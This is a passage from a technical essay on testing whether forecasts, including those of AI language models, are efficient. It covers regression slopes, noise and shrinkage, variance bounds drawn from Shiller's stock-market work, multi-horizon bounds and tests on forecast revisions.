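| Hedger | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Extreme | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Constant | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the business forecasts for 1953 to 1963, the residual part was usually the largest, and the slopes for annual levels were between 0.91 and 0.97 in eight of nine series. The forecasts of changes in industrial production that earlier looked too narrow had a slope of 1.30, but this was less than one standard error above 1.

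Forecasts can fail the joint test even when their slope is right. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, tested nine AI models that had learned from large collections of time series and had no training on the series they were forecasting. They predicted how much the prices of 50 stocks, currencies and futures would fluctuate. For forecasts one day ahead, a small version of the model Chronos-Bolt had an average slope of 0.99, yet it failed the joint test on all 50 assets. Its average intercept was slightly positive, so its forecasts were a little too low across the board. An auditor looking for over-shrinkage would be wrong to count these failures as evidence of it. (An average slope can also hide assets with slopes above and below 1.)

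At 22 days ahead, the nine models had average slopes between 0.30 and 0.68, and their forecasts explained less than 8% of the variance. The traditional statistical models in the comparison did no better. With so little information about the following month, the best forecasts would have stayed close to the average, but the nine models' forecasts varied too much.

### Noise and over-shrinkage can cancel

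A slope of 1 does not prove that a forecaster has used its information well. Measure everything as a distance from the average, and suppose the forecast is

F = k × (M + N)

where M is the conditional mean, N is noise and k is a shrinkage factor. The noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the covariance of F with the outcome is k × Var(M). The variance of F is k² × (Var(M) + Var(N)). Dividing gives

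b = s / k, where s = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(N))

Here s is the signal's share of the variance before shrinking. Noise lowers the slope and shrinking raises it. If k equals s, the two effects cancel and the slope is 1.

In the running example, the optimal forecasts are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose a coin toss for each event determines whether 0.3 is added to the forecast or subtracted from it. This noise has a variance of 0.09, the same as the optimal forecasts, so the signal's share of the total variance is one half. Halving each noisy forecast's distance from 0.5 gives 0.8 or 0.5 for the likely events and 0.5 or 0.2 for the unlikely ones. The result is the same as if the forecaster had recognized half of the events and said 0.5 for the rest.

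These forecasts pass every test of calibration, and their slope is exactly 1. Yet their mean squared error is 0.205, slightly worse than the 0.20 of the hedger, which fails the test badly. The hedger's forecasts still contain all its information, and a simple correction recovers it. No correction can recover what the noisy forecasts have lost, because nobody can tell from a 0.5 which kind of event it was given for.

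Is the shrinkage in this example a mistake? For someone who sees only one forecast per event, halving is the right response to the noise. But an AI developer can often run the model again and average the answers. Averaging removes noise and leaves k unchanged, so the slope of the averaged forecasts rises:

| Runs averaged | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| Very many | 2.00 |

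Averaged over many runs, the forecasts settle at 0.65 and 0.35, which are too cautious, and the developer should spread them out to 0.8 and 0.2. The shrinkage that was right for a single run is too strong for the average.

Two runs on the same questions are enough to estimate the noise. If the noise is independent between runs, the correlation between the two sets of forecasts is s. Dividing a single run's slope by s gives the slope that the average of very many runs would have.

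*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the numbers needed to do this for recent LLMs. Vivalt gave the models the registered plans of economics studies, mostly randomized trials, and asked them to predict the results, which became public only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. The third column below shows her slopes divided by her repeat correlations.

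| Model | Slope | Correlation between runs | Slope without run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The correction is approximate because the correlations for the two Claude models come from a larger set of questions than the slopes do, but differences between runs explain only a small part of the gap between these slopes and 1. If anything, the models' predicted effects look slightly too far apart.

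Repeated runs do not reveal mistakes that a model makes every time. If an LLM always misreads a certain kind of study plan, its errors will be the same in both runs and will count as signal. Changing the wording of the prompt or comparing different models can expose some of these errors.

Researchers cannot erase a human forecaster's memory and ask again. De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, instead compared stock analysts' earnings forecasts with statistical forecasts. They split the difference in squared error into the analysts' extra information, their bias (the predictable part of their errors) and their noise. The noise was about 60% as large as the bias, even though each forecast was already the median of several analysts' forecasts. It shrank as the number of analysts grew but did not approach zero, which suggests that analysts share some of their noise. Combining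 the analysts' forecasts with the statistical ones reduced the mean squared error by about 10% at short horizons and about a third at longer ones. De Silva and Thesmar describe this as a form of shrinkage that removes noise but also loses some information.

### The logistic version for probabilities

A straight line can be awkward for probabilities. The hedger's correction, −1 + 3 × forecast, would turn a forecast of 0.7 into an impossible 1.1. Medical statisticians avoid this by working with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. The regression becomes

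log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) call β the *calibration slope* in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*. As with b, a value above 1 means the forecasts are too cautious, and a value below 1 means they are too extreme. A model that overfits its training data typically has a slope below 1 on new patients. Statisticians check the overall level of the forecasts by fixing β at 1 and estimating only the intercept. Replacing the forecasts with the regression's fitted probabilities is called Platt scaling, a common remedy for miscalibrated LLMs.

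The hedger's forecast of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41, and the events it applies to have true log-odds of 1.39, so the hedger's calibration slope is 3.4. The logistic version would turn a forecast of 0.7 from the hedger into 0.95.

The calibration slope can't be computed directly from forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. An auditor of the extreme forecaster must first replace them with less certain values. Using 0.99 and 0.01 gives a calibration slope of 0.30, while 0.999 and 0.001 give 0.20. The choice is arbitrary, and it could largely determine the result for a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which answered 0 or 100 for most of Fezzi's cancer trials. The ordinary slope, which doesn't require replacing any forecasts, is 0.6 for the extreme forecaster.

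### How many questions an auditor needs

The standard error of a regression slope is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by √n times the standard deviation of the predictor. The residual variance is (1 − R²) × Var(Y), and b² × Var(F) equals R² × Var(Y). Putting these together gives

standard error of b ≈ b × √((1 − R²) / (R² × n))

The factor b in front makes little difference when the slope is near 1. Forecasts with little information need far larger samples, because R² is in the denominator. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts pain in patients with chronic low back pain. Estimating its slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide would require 258 patients if R² is 0.40 and 400 if it is 0.30.

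World events are often harder to forecast than that. Suppose R² is 0.2, so that the standard error is about 2/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the slope's distance from 1 must be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 780 independent questions. A true slope of 1.2 also makes the standard error a fifth larger, which raises the number to about 1,130. Large faults are much easier to detect, and about 30 events would be enough to find the hedger's slope of 3 or the extreme forecaster's 0.6.

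Small samples can make a good forecaster look bad. Riley and colleagues took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the apparent risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

Questions that share a cause provide less evidence than their number suggests. Forty questions about one election may all turn on the same polling error. If each group contains m questions, a common approximation divides the number of questions by

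1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the correlation between forecasts in the same group and r₂ is the correlation between their errors.

This matters for Vivalt's slopes, which come from 862 questions about 21 papers, or about 41 questions per paper. Her error figures for GPT-6 Astra imply an R² of roughly 0.35. If the questions were independent, the standard error of its slope would be about 0.04, and a slope of 0.86 would clearly be below 1. But if both correlations were 0.3, the 862 questions would carry only as much information as fewer than 190 independent ones. The standard error would then be about 0.09, and chance could explain the gap. An auditor with the data can compute standard errors clustered by paper instead of guessing the correlations.

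Forecasts made at regular intervals have a similar problem. The annual inflation figures for March and April share eleven monthly price changes, so a surprise in one carries over to the next. Economists usually use Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation between errors that are close in time. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* allows for correlation between errors up to 12 months apart.

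### When a slope other than 1 is not a mistake

The test assumes that the forecaster wants to minimize squared error. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, argue that a good forecast leads to low losses in the decisions people base on it, and that most studies assume squared error without asking whether it suits the decision. A baker who loses more from an empty shelf than from stale bread should bake more than expected sales. If she adds 20 loaves to her forecast for every shop, her forecasts are too high on average but the slope is still 1. If she adds 25% instead, because busy shops are harder to predict, the slope falls to 1/1.25 = 0.8.

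Forecasters who aim for the median instead of the mean can also fail the test. Price volatility has occasional extreme values, which pull its mean above its median. Chronos-Bolt forecasts quantiles, such as the median, and this may be why its volatility forecasts were too low.

The economist Carlos Capistrán attributed changes in the direction of the Federal Reserve's forecast errors to changes in which errors the Fed most wanted to avoid. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, object that shifting preferences can explain any pattern after the fact. An auditor should therefore accept a forecaster's preferences as a defense of biased forecasts only if those preferences were known in advance. This defense rarely applies to an LLM on a benchmark that announces a squared-error score.

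Another explanation, from Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, is that forecasts can change what happens. In their model, a forecaster learns where inflation is heading and publishes a forecast, aiming only to minimize squared error. A policymaker then pushes inflation toward a target, but the forecaster cannot fully predict how hard.

If the forecaster knew exactly how the policymaker would react, it would include the reaction in the forecast, and the slope would be 1. When the forecaster is unsure how strongly the policymaker will react, a forecast far from the target makes inflation harder to predict, because it provokes a large reaction. The forecaster then does better by moving the forecast toward the target, which adds some bias but makes the outcome more predictable.

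The resulting slope depends on how the policymaker reads the forecast. Let μ be the average strength of the reaction, where 1 means that policy fully offsets any deviation from the target, and let τ² be the variance of that strength. If the policymaker takes the forecast at face value, the slope is 1 + τ²/(1 + μ), which is 1.05 when μ = 0.98 and τ² = 0.1. If the policymaker instead infers what the forecaster saw and reacts to that, the same values give a slope of −0.22. Policy then offsets almost everything the forecaster sees, so inflation ends up near the target whatever the forecast was. In this second case, the slope is zero at μ = 1.

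Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare this with the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts for four quarters ahead, using a ten-year moving window. The slope was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. By the mid-2000s it was clearly negative, and toward the end of the sample, in 2016, it was indistinguishable from zero. They do not claim that feedback is the only cause. But from the regression alone, a slope near zero could mean either that the forecasts were useless or that policymakers used them well.

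Errors in the data can also move the slope, but random errors in recorded numerical outcomes leave it unchanged on average and only make the estimate of it less precise. Vivalt's outcomes are estimates from finite samples. On the questions where she could adjust for sampling error, it accounted for almost 40% of GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error.

Yes/no outcomes behave differently, because a wrong record always turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. If a benchmark records 5% of its outcomes incorrectly, events with a true chance of 80% appear to happen 77% of the time, and those with a true chance of 20% appear to happen 23% of the time. The optimal forecaster's slope therefore drops from 1 to 0.9, which makes the forecaster look overconfident.

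The slopes that Mincer and Zarnowitz found for forecasts of changes were mostly between 0.50 and 0.87, well below those for levels. They attributed this partly to errors in the preliminary starting figures, which act as noise and lower the slope, and partly to forecasters' failure to make full use of the latest figures.

### The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts

In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) ran the regression on the bank's forecasts of half-yearly inflation since 1999. They fitted a separate line for each horizon and used standard errors that allow for correlation over time.

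| Quarters ahead | Forecasts | Slope | Standard error | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The joint test fails only at four quarters. The average error there is small, so an auditor who looked only at averages would miss the problem. The slope of 0.42 means that when one forecast was one point higher than another, inflation was on average only 0.42 points higher.

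Seong and Lee conclude that the forecasts lean toward the bank's inflation target. This seems at odds with a slope below 1, because leaning toward a fixed target makes forecasts too close together, which should push the slope above 1. But by the formula b = s/k, forecasts can stay too close to the target and still have a slope below 1 if much of their remaining variation has little to do with later inflation. The target itself moved, from 3% for much of the period to 2% from 2016, and forecasts that followed it would have moved too, whether or not inflation did.

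They found evidence of the lean toward the target by splitting the forecasts according to whether inflation was below or above the target when the bank made them. Both one quarter and three quarters ahead, the bank predicted too much inflation when inflation was below the target and too little when it was above.

The result at one quarter ahead is weaker than it looks. Seong and Lee grouped a forecast for the first half of 2021, for example, by actual inflation in the first quarter of that year. That quarter was half of the forecast period and had not ended when the bank published. They were therefore partly grouping by outcome, which makes even an ideal forecaster look too timid. At three quarters ahead the periods do not overlap, so the pattern is more convincing, but it rests on 15 forecasts in the below-target group and 10 in the above-target group.

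Feedback may also have lowered the slopes at longer horizons. The Bank of Korea sets interest rates to bring inflation back to its target, and over a year its policy has time to work. The bank may have acted on its staff's forecasts and prevented some of the inflation they had rightly expected.

Seong and Lee also tested whether the regression could improve later forecasts, and it consistently failed to, even when they fitted separate lines for periods below and above the target. Adding a fraction of the bank's previous error to each new forecast worked better at first. At one quarter ahead, this reduced the root mean squared error by 26% between 2016 and 2019, but increased it by 4% between 2020 and early 2024, when the pandemic and the surge in prices that followed had changed the pattern of errors.

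## What variance bounds can and cannot show

An auditor who cannot match each forecast to its outcome can still compare how much the two vary. For an efficient forecaster, the forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, and the outcome's variance is at least as large:

Var(F) = Cov(F, Y) ≤ Var(Y)

Economists call the comparison of the two variances a *variance bound*. Forecasts violate it if they vary more than the outcomes. Forecasts that vary too little never violate it, and a constant forecast satisfies it by the widest possible margin. The equality on the left, which is equivalent to an efficiency slope of 1, can show either error, because forecasts are too far apart if their variance exceeds their covariance with the outcomes and too close together if it is smaller.

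Suppose 30% of the events in a question set happen, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An AI forecasts 0.64 for 30% of the questions and 0.15 for the rest, which gives its forecasts a variance of 0.05. Whether that is too little depends on what happened:

| Events that happened at 0.64 | Events that happened at 0.15 | Covariance | Mean squared error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
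| 51% | 21% | 0.03 | 0.20 | Over-dispersed |
| 64% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.16 | Efficient |
| 85% | 7% | 0.08 | 0.10 | Over-shrunk |

All three cases satisfy the variance bound, because their variance of 0.05 is far below the limit of 0.21, so only the covariance distinguishes them. The over-shrunk forecasts have the lowest error because they sort the events best, but spreading them out would cut the error further, to 0.08.

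The bound is close to useless for probabilities. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so probabilities that average m have a variance of at most m(1 − m). If the average forecast equals the base rate, that maximum equals the variance of the outcomes, so no set of probabilities can violate the bound. Even the extreme forecaster in the running example only reaches it, since the forecasts and the outcomes both have a variance of 0.25. The bound is more useful for prices and other quantities with no upper limit.

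### Stock prices and dividends

In the simplest model of an efficient market, a stock's price is the best forecast of the present value of all its future dividends. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested this by calculating the value being forecast, the *perfect-foresight price* that investors would have paid if they had known every later dividend.

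Shiller adjusted prices and dividends for inflation and divided both by their long-run growth trend. For the discount rate r he used the average dividend divided by the average price, which was 4.8% for the Standard and Poor's index. Nobody knew the dividends after 1978, so he set the perfect-foresight price for 1979 equal to the average price over the whole sample. He then worked backward one year at a time:

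perfect-foresight price this year = (dividend this year + perfect-foresight price next year) / (1 + r)

Discounting makes the assumed end value matter less and less in earlier years. By 1871 it had a weight of only 0.6%.

| Index | Standard deviation of actual price | Standard deviation of perfect-foresight price | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and Poor's, 1871–1979 | 50.1 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.39 |
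| Modified Dow Jones, 1928–1979 | 355.9 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 0.16 |

Under the bound, the actual price should vary no more than the perfect-foresight price, but it varied more. The perfect-foresight price hardly moved because dividends recover from slumps. Even during the Great Depression, the dividends of the Standard and Poor's companies were 10% to 25% below trend in only four years. The variance of the actual price should also equal its covariance with the perfect-foresight price, but for the longer series the variance was about 2,500 and the covariance only about 180.

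In *The Present-Value Relation*, Porter and LeRoy (1981) independently derived a series of increasingly sharp bounds and applied them to the prices and earnings of US corporations. Shiller reports that they tested the basic bound and an equality involving the size of price surprises, and that postwar data violated both.

A violation is evidence against the whole model, which assumes both rational forecasts and a constant discount rate. Prices could have varied this much even with rational forecasts if the rate investors demanded had changed enough. Shiller calculated that the rate's standard deviation would have to be at least 4.4 percentage points, which implies real rates ranging from about −4% to 13.5%. He thought such large movements unlikely. He also acknowledged that investors might have been right to fear disasters that never came, but he doubted it because a century had passed without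 one.

### The critics and the replies

Even in a perfectly efficient market, the bound can appear to fail. Flavin (1983), in *Excess Volatility in the Financial Markets*, imagined a bond market in which the yield on a 20-year bond is the best forecast of average short-term interest rates over those 20 years. The perfect-foresight yield has a true variance of 3.80 and the actual yield has a variance of 0.62, so the bound holds with plenty of room. She then calculated how often an auditor with 100 quarters of data would find a violation:

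| Auditor's method | Chance of a false violation |
|---|---|
| Knows the true average and all later interest rates | 6.6% |
| Estimates the average from the sample | 16.8% |
| Estimates the average and assumes an end value, as Shiller did | 99.9% |

The upper limit looks too low because auditors measure variance around the sample's own average, which is closer to the data than the true average is. This matters little for a series that fluctuates quickly. But a slow-moving series may spend the whole sample on one side of its true average, and then the measured variance is much too small. The perfect-foresight yield, whose variance sets the upper limit, moves more slowly than the actual yield, so its variance is underestimated more. Fixing its end value at the sample average removes still more variation.

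Flavin's example uses bonds and only 25 years of data. For a related bound on stock returns, she expected the bias from estimating the average to make little difference over a century, but she was less sure about the effect of removing the growth trend. Kleidon (1986) made the small-sample objection for stocks in *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models*. According to LeRoy and Steigerwald, Shiller replied in 1988 that his estimate was biased under Kleidon's assumptions, but that simulations showed the bias was too small to explain the actual violation.

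*Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market Prices* (Marsh and Merton, 1986) challenged Shiller's assumption that dividends keep returning to a fixed growth trend. If dividends wander without returning to a trend, they have no fixed variance that could serve as a limit, and the variance an auditor measures depends on the length of the record.

*Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* (West, 1986) answered both objections by testing the size of surprises instead of the spread of prices. Someone who forecasts dividends from past dividends alone knows less than investors do, so their forecasts have larger errors. Each error is a discounted sum of the surprises still to come, so this forecaster's surprises must also be larger, and their size sets an upper limit on the surprises in stock prices. The limit holds even if dividends wander, and it doesn't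 require a perfect-foresight price.

Using Shiller's data, West found that the variance of price surprises was 4 to 20 times its limit. A small simulation suggested that sampling bias could not account for the excess. West's result makes it hard to dismiss the original finding as a statistical artifact, though it still assumes a constant discount rate and no speculative bubbles. Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, found that the excess was still large between 1963 and 2018, but a third smaller than in Shiller's sample.

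The bound reverses when auditors compare changes instead of levels. Engel (2004), in *Some New Variance Bounds for Asset Prices*, showed that rational prices should change at least as much from one period to the next as perfect-foresight prices do, because rational prices respond to news that perfect-foresight prices already reflect.

### Why the inequality is a weak test

How much rational prices should vary depends on how much investors know. The model does not specify this, so an auditor cannot tell how far below the upper limit the variance of a rational price should be. LeRoy and Steigerwald conclude that the inequality is essentially untestable, and they prefer tests based on an equality. Their test adds the variance of the price to a multiple of the variance of returns, and the total should equal the variance of the perfect-foresight price. This total does not depend on how much investors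 know, because more information raises the price term and lowers the return term by the same amount.

To compare the tests, LeRoy and Steigerwald simulated 117 years of dividends and prices 10,000 times, once with rational prices and once with random noise added to the ratio of price to dividend. They set each test to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. These are the results when investors could see dividends two years ahead:

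| Test | Rejects rational prices | Rejects noisy prices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 3% | 4% |
| Equality, perfect-foresight price built from the data | 5% | 66% |
| Equality, using the correct model of dividends | 4% | 99% |

The inequality detected the noise no better than chance. On average, the perfect-foresight variance exceeded the actual variance by 77, and the noise reduced that gap by only 1. The 99% figure is probably optimistic, since an auditor of real data would not know the correct model of dividends.

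### Short AI track records

AI systems have far shorter records than the stock market, and a short record may contain too few rare events to test the bound reliably. Suppose an AI forecasts 50 independent accidents, correctly giving half of them a 1% chance and half a 3% chance. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens. The outcomes would then have zero variance, and the AI would violate the bound because its correct forecasts differ between the two groups. Shiller had a similar worry about disasters that never happened.

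Flavin's problem arises with quantities that change slowly. She estimated that in 61 months of data on US short-term interest rates, the measured standard deviation would be only about 53% of the true one. With 24 months, her formula gives 36%. An AI's forecasts of interest rates would also vary less than usual over such a short period, but not necessarily in the same proportion, so comparing the two variances could mislead in either direction. More questions about interest rates in the same two years would not help much. The auditor needs a longer period or questions about many unrelated quantities.

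In *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, Merton (1985) warned that researchers had tested so many ideas on the same stock prices that the usual significance levels overstated the evidence, both for and against rational markets. He compared this to finding the student with the longest run of heads among 3,000 coin-flippers and then calculating how unlikely that run was. Significance levels can mislead in the same way when many teams search one benchmark for signs of AI bias.

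### A minimum variance

Low variance can violate a different bound, which compares two forecasters. If both are efficient and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one's forecasts must vary at least as much as the other's.

Suppose an AI sees a market price P before giving its forecast F, and the price is calibrated, so that events priced at 0.7 happen 70% of the time. The AI may know other things that justify going above 0.7 for some of these events and below it for others. But if the AI is efficient, its forecasts for events priced at 0.7 must still average 0.7, because that is how often the events happen. The same is true at every price, and the law of total variance gives

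Var(F) = Var(P) + E[Var(F|P)] ≥ Var(P)

In the running example, suppose the market gives the optimal forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, which have a variance of 0.09. An AI that copied the price would have the same variance. If it could also divide the events priced at 0.8 into equal groups with true chances of 0.9 and 0.7, and those priced at 0.2 into equal groups with true chances of 0.3 and 0.1, its variance would be 0.10. The hedger's variance is 0.01, and if the hedger has seen the price, a lack of information can no longer explain why its variance is below 0.09.

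Noise can hide the fault here too. Adding random noise of plus or minus 0.28 to the hedger's forecasts raises their variance to almost 0.09, just short of the minimum. An auditor can still detect the fault by averaging the AI's forecasts at each price. The noise cancels out, leaving averages of 0.6 and 0.4 where they should be 0.8 and 0.2. This check needs no outcomes if earlier data have established that the market is calibrated.

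The argument depends on several conditions:

- The price must be calibrated on the questions in the audit. If prices are too extreme, a good AI will pull them toward the average, and its forecasts may properly vary less than the prices. The auditor should then recalibrate the prices and use their corrected variance as the minimum.
- The AI must have seen the price itself. An AI that works from news articles may know less than the traders, and then there is no minimum.
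- The AI's aim must be to minimize squared error. A prompt that asks for an opinion independent of the market gives the AI a reason to ignore the price.
- Both variances must come from the same questions, and nobody may have selected those questions by their outcomes.

Under these conditions, even a comparison limited to events that happened is informative. An efficient forecaster's average forecast for such events equals the base rate plus the variance of its forecasts divided by the base rate. In the example, this average is 0.68 for the market and 0.70 for the better informed AI. Missing information could explain the low probabilities on Prophet Arena only if the models had not seen the market prices. If they had seen the prices and the prices were calibrated, an average below the market's would be evidence of a fault in the models' forecasts.

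### Asking again as the date approaches

An AI can also serve as its own less informed rival. If an auditor asks it the same question three months before a deadline and again one week before, the later forecast should draw on everything behind the earlier one. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive what this implies for efficient forecasts of the same events:

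- The variance of the forecasts should rise, or at least not fall, as the date approaches.
- The mean squared error should fall, or at least not rise.
- The covariance between forecasts and outcomes should rise or stay level.
- The variance of the revisions between two dates should be no more than twice their covariance with the outcome.

For an efficient forecaster, the forecast variance and the squared error add up to the variance of the outcomes at every date. The following table uses the earlier base rate of 0.3 and compares an efficient AI with one that has the same information but always halves its distance from 0.3:

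| Days before deadline | Efficient: variance | Efficient: squared error | Efficient: sum | Halved: variance | Halved: squared error | Halved: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The AI that halves its forecasts satisfies every bound, because shrinking all of them by the same factor leaves the trends intact. To detect this, we can add the variance of the forecasts to their mean squared error and compare the sum with the variance of the outcomes. When forecasts are right on average, a smaller sum means over-shrinkage and a larger one means over-dispersion. This is equivalent to testing whether the variance of the forecasts equals their covariance with the outcomes.

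The bounds can also reveal faults that the equality does not. Suppose an AI gives the optimal forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 a month ahead. A week ahead, it gives the noisy forecasts from the discussion of slopes, in which noise and shrinkage cancel: 0.8 or 0.5 for likely events, and 0.5 or 0.2 for unlikely ones. Both sets have a slope of 1. But the variance has fallen from 0.09 to 0.045 and the squared error has risen from 0.16 to 0.205, so the AI has lost information.

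Some of these tests work before any question resolves. Patton and Timmermann use the latest forecast in place of the outcome, because an efficient early forecast should also predict the later one correctly on average. This checks only whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, so an AI that misread every question in the same way could pass.

Some bounds detect faults far more often than others. Patton and Timmermann simulated 100 observations with forecasts at four or eight horizons. When they added equal noise to the forecasts at every horizon, the test on revisions detected it in about 70% to 99% of simulations, while the test on forecast variance rarely did. When the noise was greater at longer horizons, the test on forecast variance detected it 45% of the time with four horizons and every time with eight. The test on squared error, which is the best known, almost never detected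 the noise in either case.

They also applied the tests to the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth and inflation from the 1980s and 1990s, made up to five quarters ahead. For one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator, the forecasts varied more at long horizons than at short ones, the opposite of what efficiency requires. A combined test rejected efficiency for all three series. However, these forecasts sometimes assumed a particular path for interest rates, so they may not have been the staff's best guesses.

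The individual results also depended on the period. When Patton and Timmermann included ten quarters with incomplete sets of forecasts, three of the five bound violations for the GDP deflator disappeared. Croushore (2012) argues in *Comment* that whether forecasts are rational may depend on the sub-sample as well as the horizon. An AI auditor could check this by running the tests separately on different topics or months.

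To apply the bounds to an AI, an auditor should choose the questions and forecast dates in advance, and use the same questions at every date. Questions such as "Will this happen by December 31?" resolve early if the answer is Yes. If the auditor drops them once they resolve, most of the questions left near the deadline will be about events that never happen, and the variance of good forecasts may fall. The auditor can avoid this by keeping resolved questions in the set, with a forecast of 1 from then on. Counting the days back from when each question resolved would also let the outcome affect the comparison.

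The AI's information must accumulate as well. A model that starts a new search each time may miss an important article that it found a month earlier. Its squared error could then rise even if it makes the best use of what it finds. Including the earlier articles in each new prompt would distinguish poor searching from poor judgment. A model with no search tool and no new training gets no new information between the dates except how much time is left, so there is little reason to expect its forecasts to become more varied.

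The auditor should ask the AI each question several times at each date and average the answers, because noise adds variance and can make the AI appear to have learned something. The auditor can estimate the margin of error for each comparison by resampling whole questions, or groups of related questions, with all their forecasts kept together.

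## Testing how forecasts are revised

If an AI gives a merger a 60% chance of going through but expects to raise that to 70% next week, it already has a reason to think 60% is too low, and it should say 70% now. Forecasters who use what they know don't make predictable revisions. An auditor can test whether revisions are predictable, often before any question resolves.

In symbols, let F₁ be today's forecast, based on the information X₁, and let F₂ be next week's forecast, based on X₂. If both are conditional means and the forecaster forgets nothing in between, then

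E[F₂ | X₁] = E[ E[Y | X₂] | X₁ ] = E[Y | X₁] = F₁

The middle step is the *law of iterated expectations*. New information splits today's cases into smaller groups, and the averages of those groups must average to today's forecast. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The forecast error is the last revision, from the final forecast to the outcome, so nothing the forecaster knew can predict the error either.

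Only the average revision has to be zero. For example, a candidate who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 10% chance of making one in each of the last three weeks, starts with a 73% chance of winning. His chance rises by 8 points after a first week without a gaffe and falls by 73 if he makes one. A rise is nine times as likely as a fall, but the fall is nine times as large, so the two balance. An auditor who repeated the error of grouping by outcome, and looked only at elections that such candidates won, would see only upward revisions and might conclude that the forecaster was slow to react.

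### Regressions on past revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if their revisions and errors are uncorrelated with all earlier revisions. To test this, an auditor can regress each revision on the previous revision of the same forecast. A positive slope means the forecaster responds to news gradually. For example, an AI that moves only halfway toward the right answer each week will follow a rise of 4 points with further rises of 2 and 1, even without more news. A negative slope means the forecaster tends to take back part of each revision.

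Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation. A forecast of a single event gives few revisions, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposed pooling many events to make the test more powerful. Pooling suits AI forecasts because asking a model hundreds of questions on several dates is cheap.

The *Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression*, which the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015, uses the final error instead of the next revision:

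outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + residual

If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecaster underreacted. For example, a value of 0.5 means that revisions should have been one and a half times as large. If b is negative, the forecaster overreacted.

In the running example, suppose every forecaster begins with the base rate of 0.5 and then learns which half an event belongs to.

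| Forecaster | Revision for likely events | Average error afterward | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedger | +0.1 | +0.2 | 2 |
| Extreme | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constant | 0 | +0.3 | undefined |

Here b equals the efficiency slope minus 1, because everyone started from the same number. The two tests differ when the earlier forecasts vary. Suppose an AI's forecasts last week were correct and had a variance of 0.09, and this week's news justifies revisions with a variance of 0.005. If the AI makes every revision twice as large as it should, its efficiency slope is 0.91, close enough to 1 that an auditor could easily miss the overreaction, but b is −0.5.

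Noise makes a forecaster appear to overreact. When noise raises today's forecast, it also raises today's revision and lowers the final error (outcome minus forecast), and it usually disappears in the next revision. If the noise in each forecast has the same variance as the revisions that the news justifies, both regressions give a slope of −1/3, even though the AI understands the news perfectly. An auditor can reduce this problem by averaging repeated runs, or by taking the error from one run and the revision from another so that the same noise cannot appear in both.

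### Why an average of rational forecasters seems to underreact

Suppose four forecasters predict the total of four dice. Before seeing any dice, they all say 14. Each then sees a different die and makes the best possible forecast by adding 10.5, the expected total of the other three, to the number on it. Each forecaster's error is therefore uncorrelated with their own revision.

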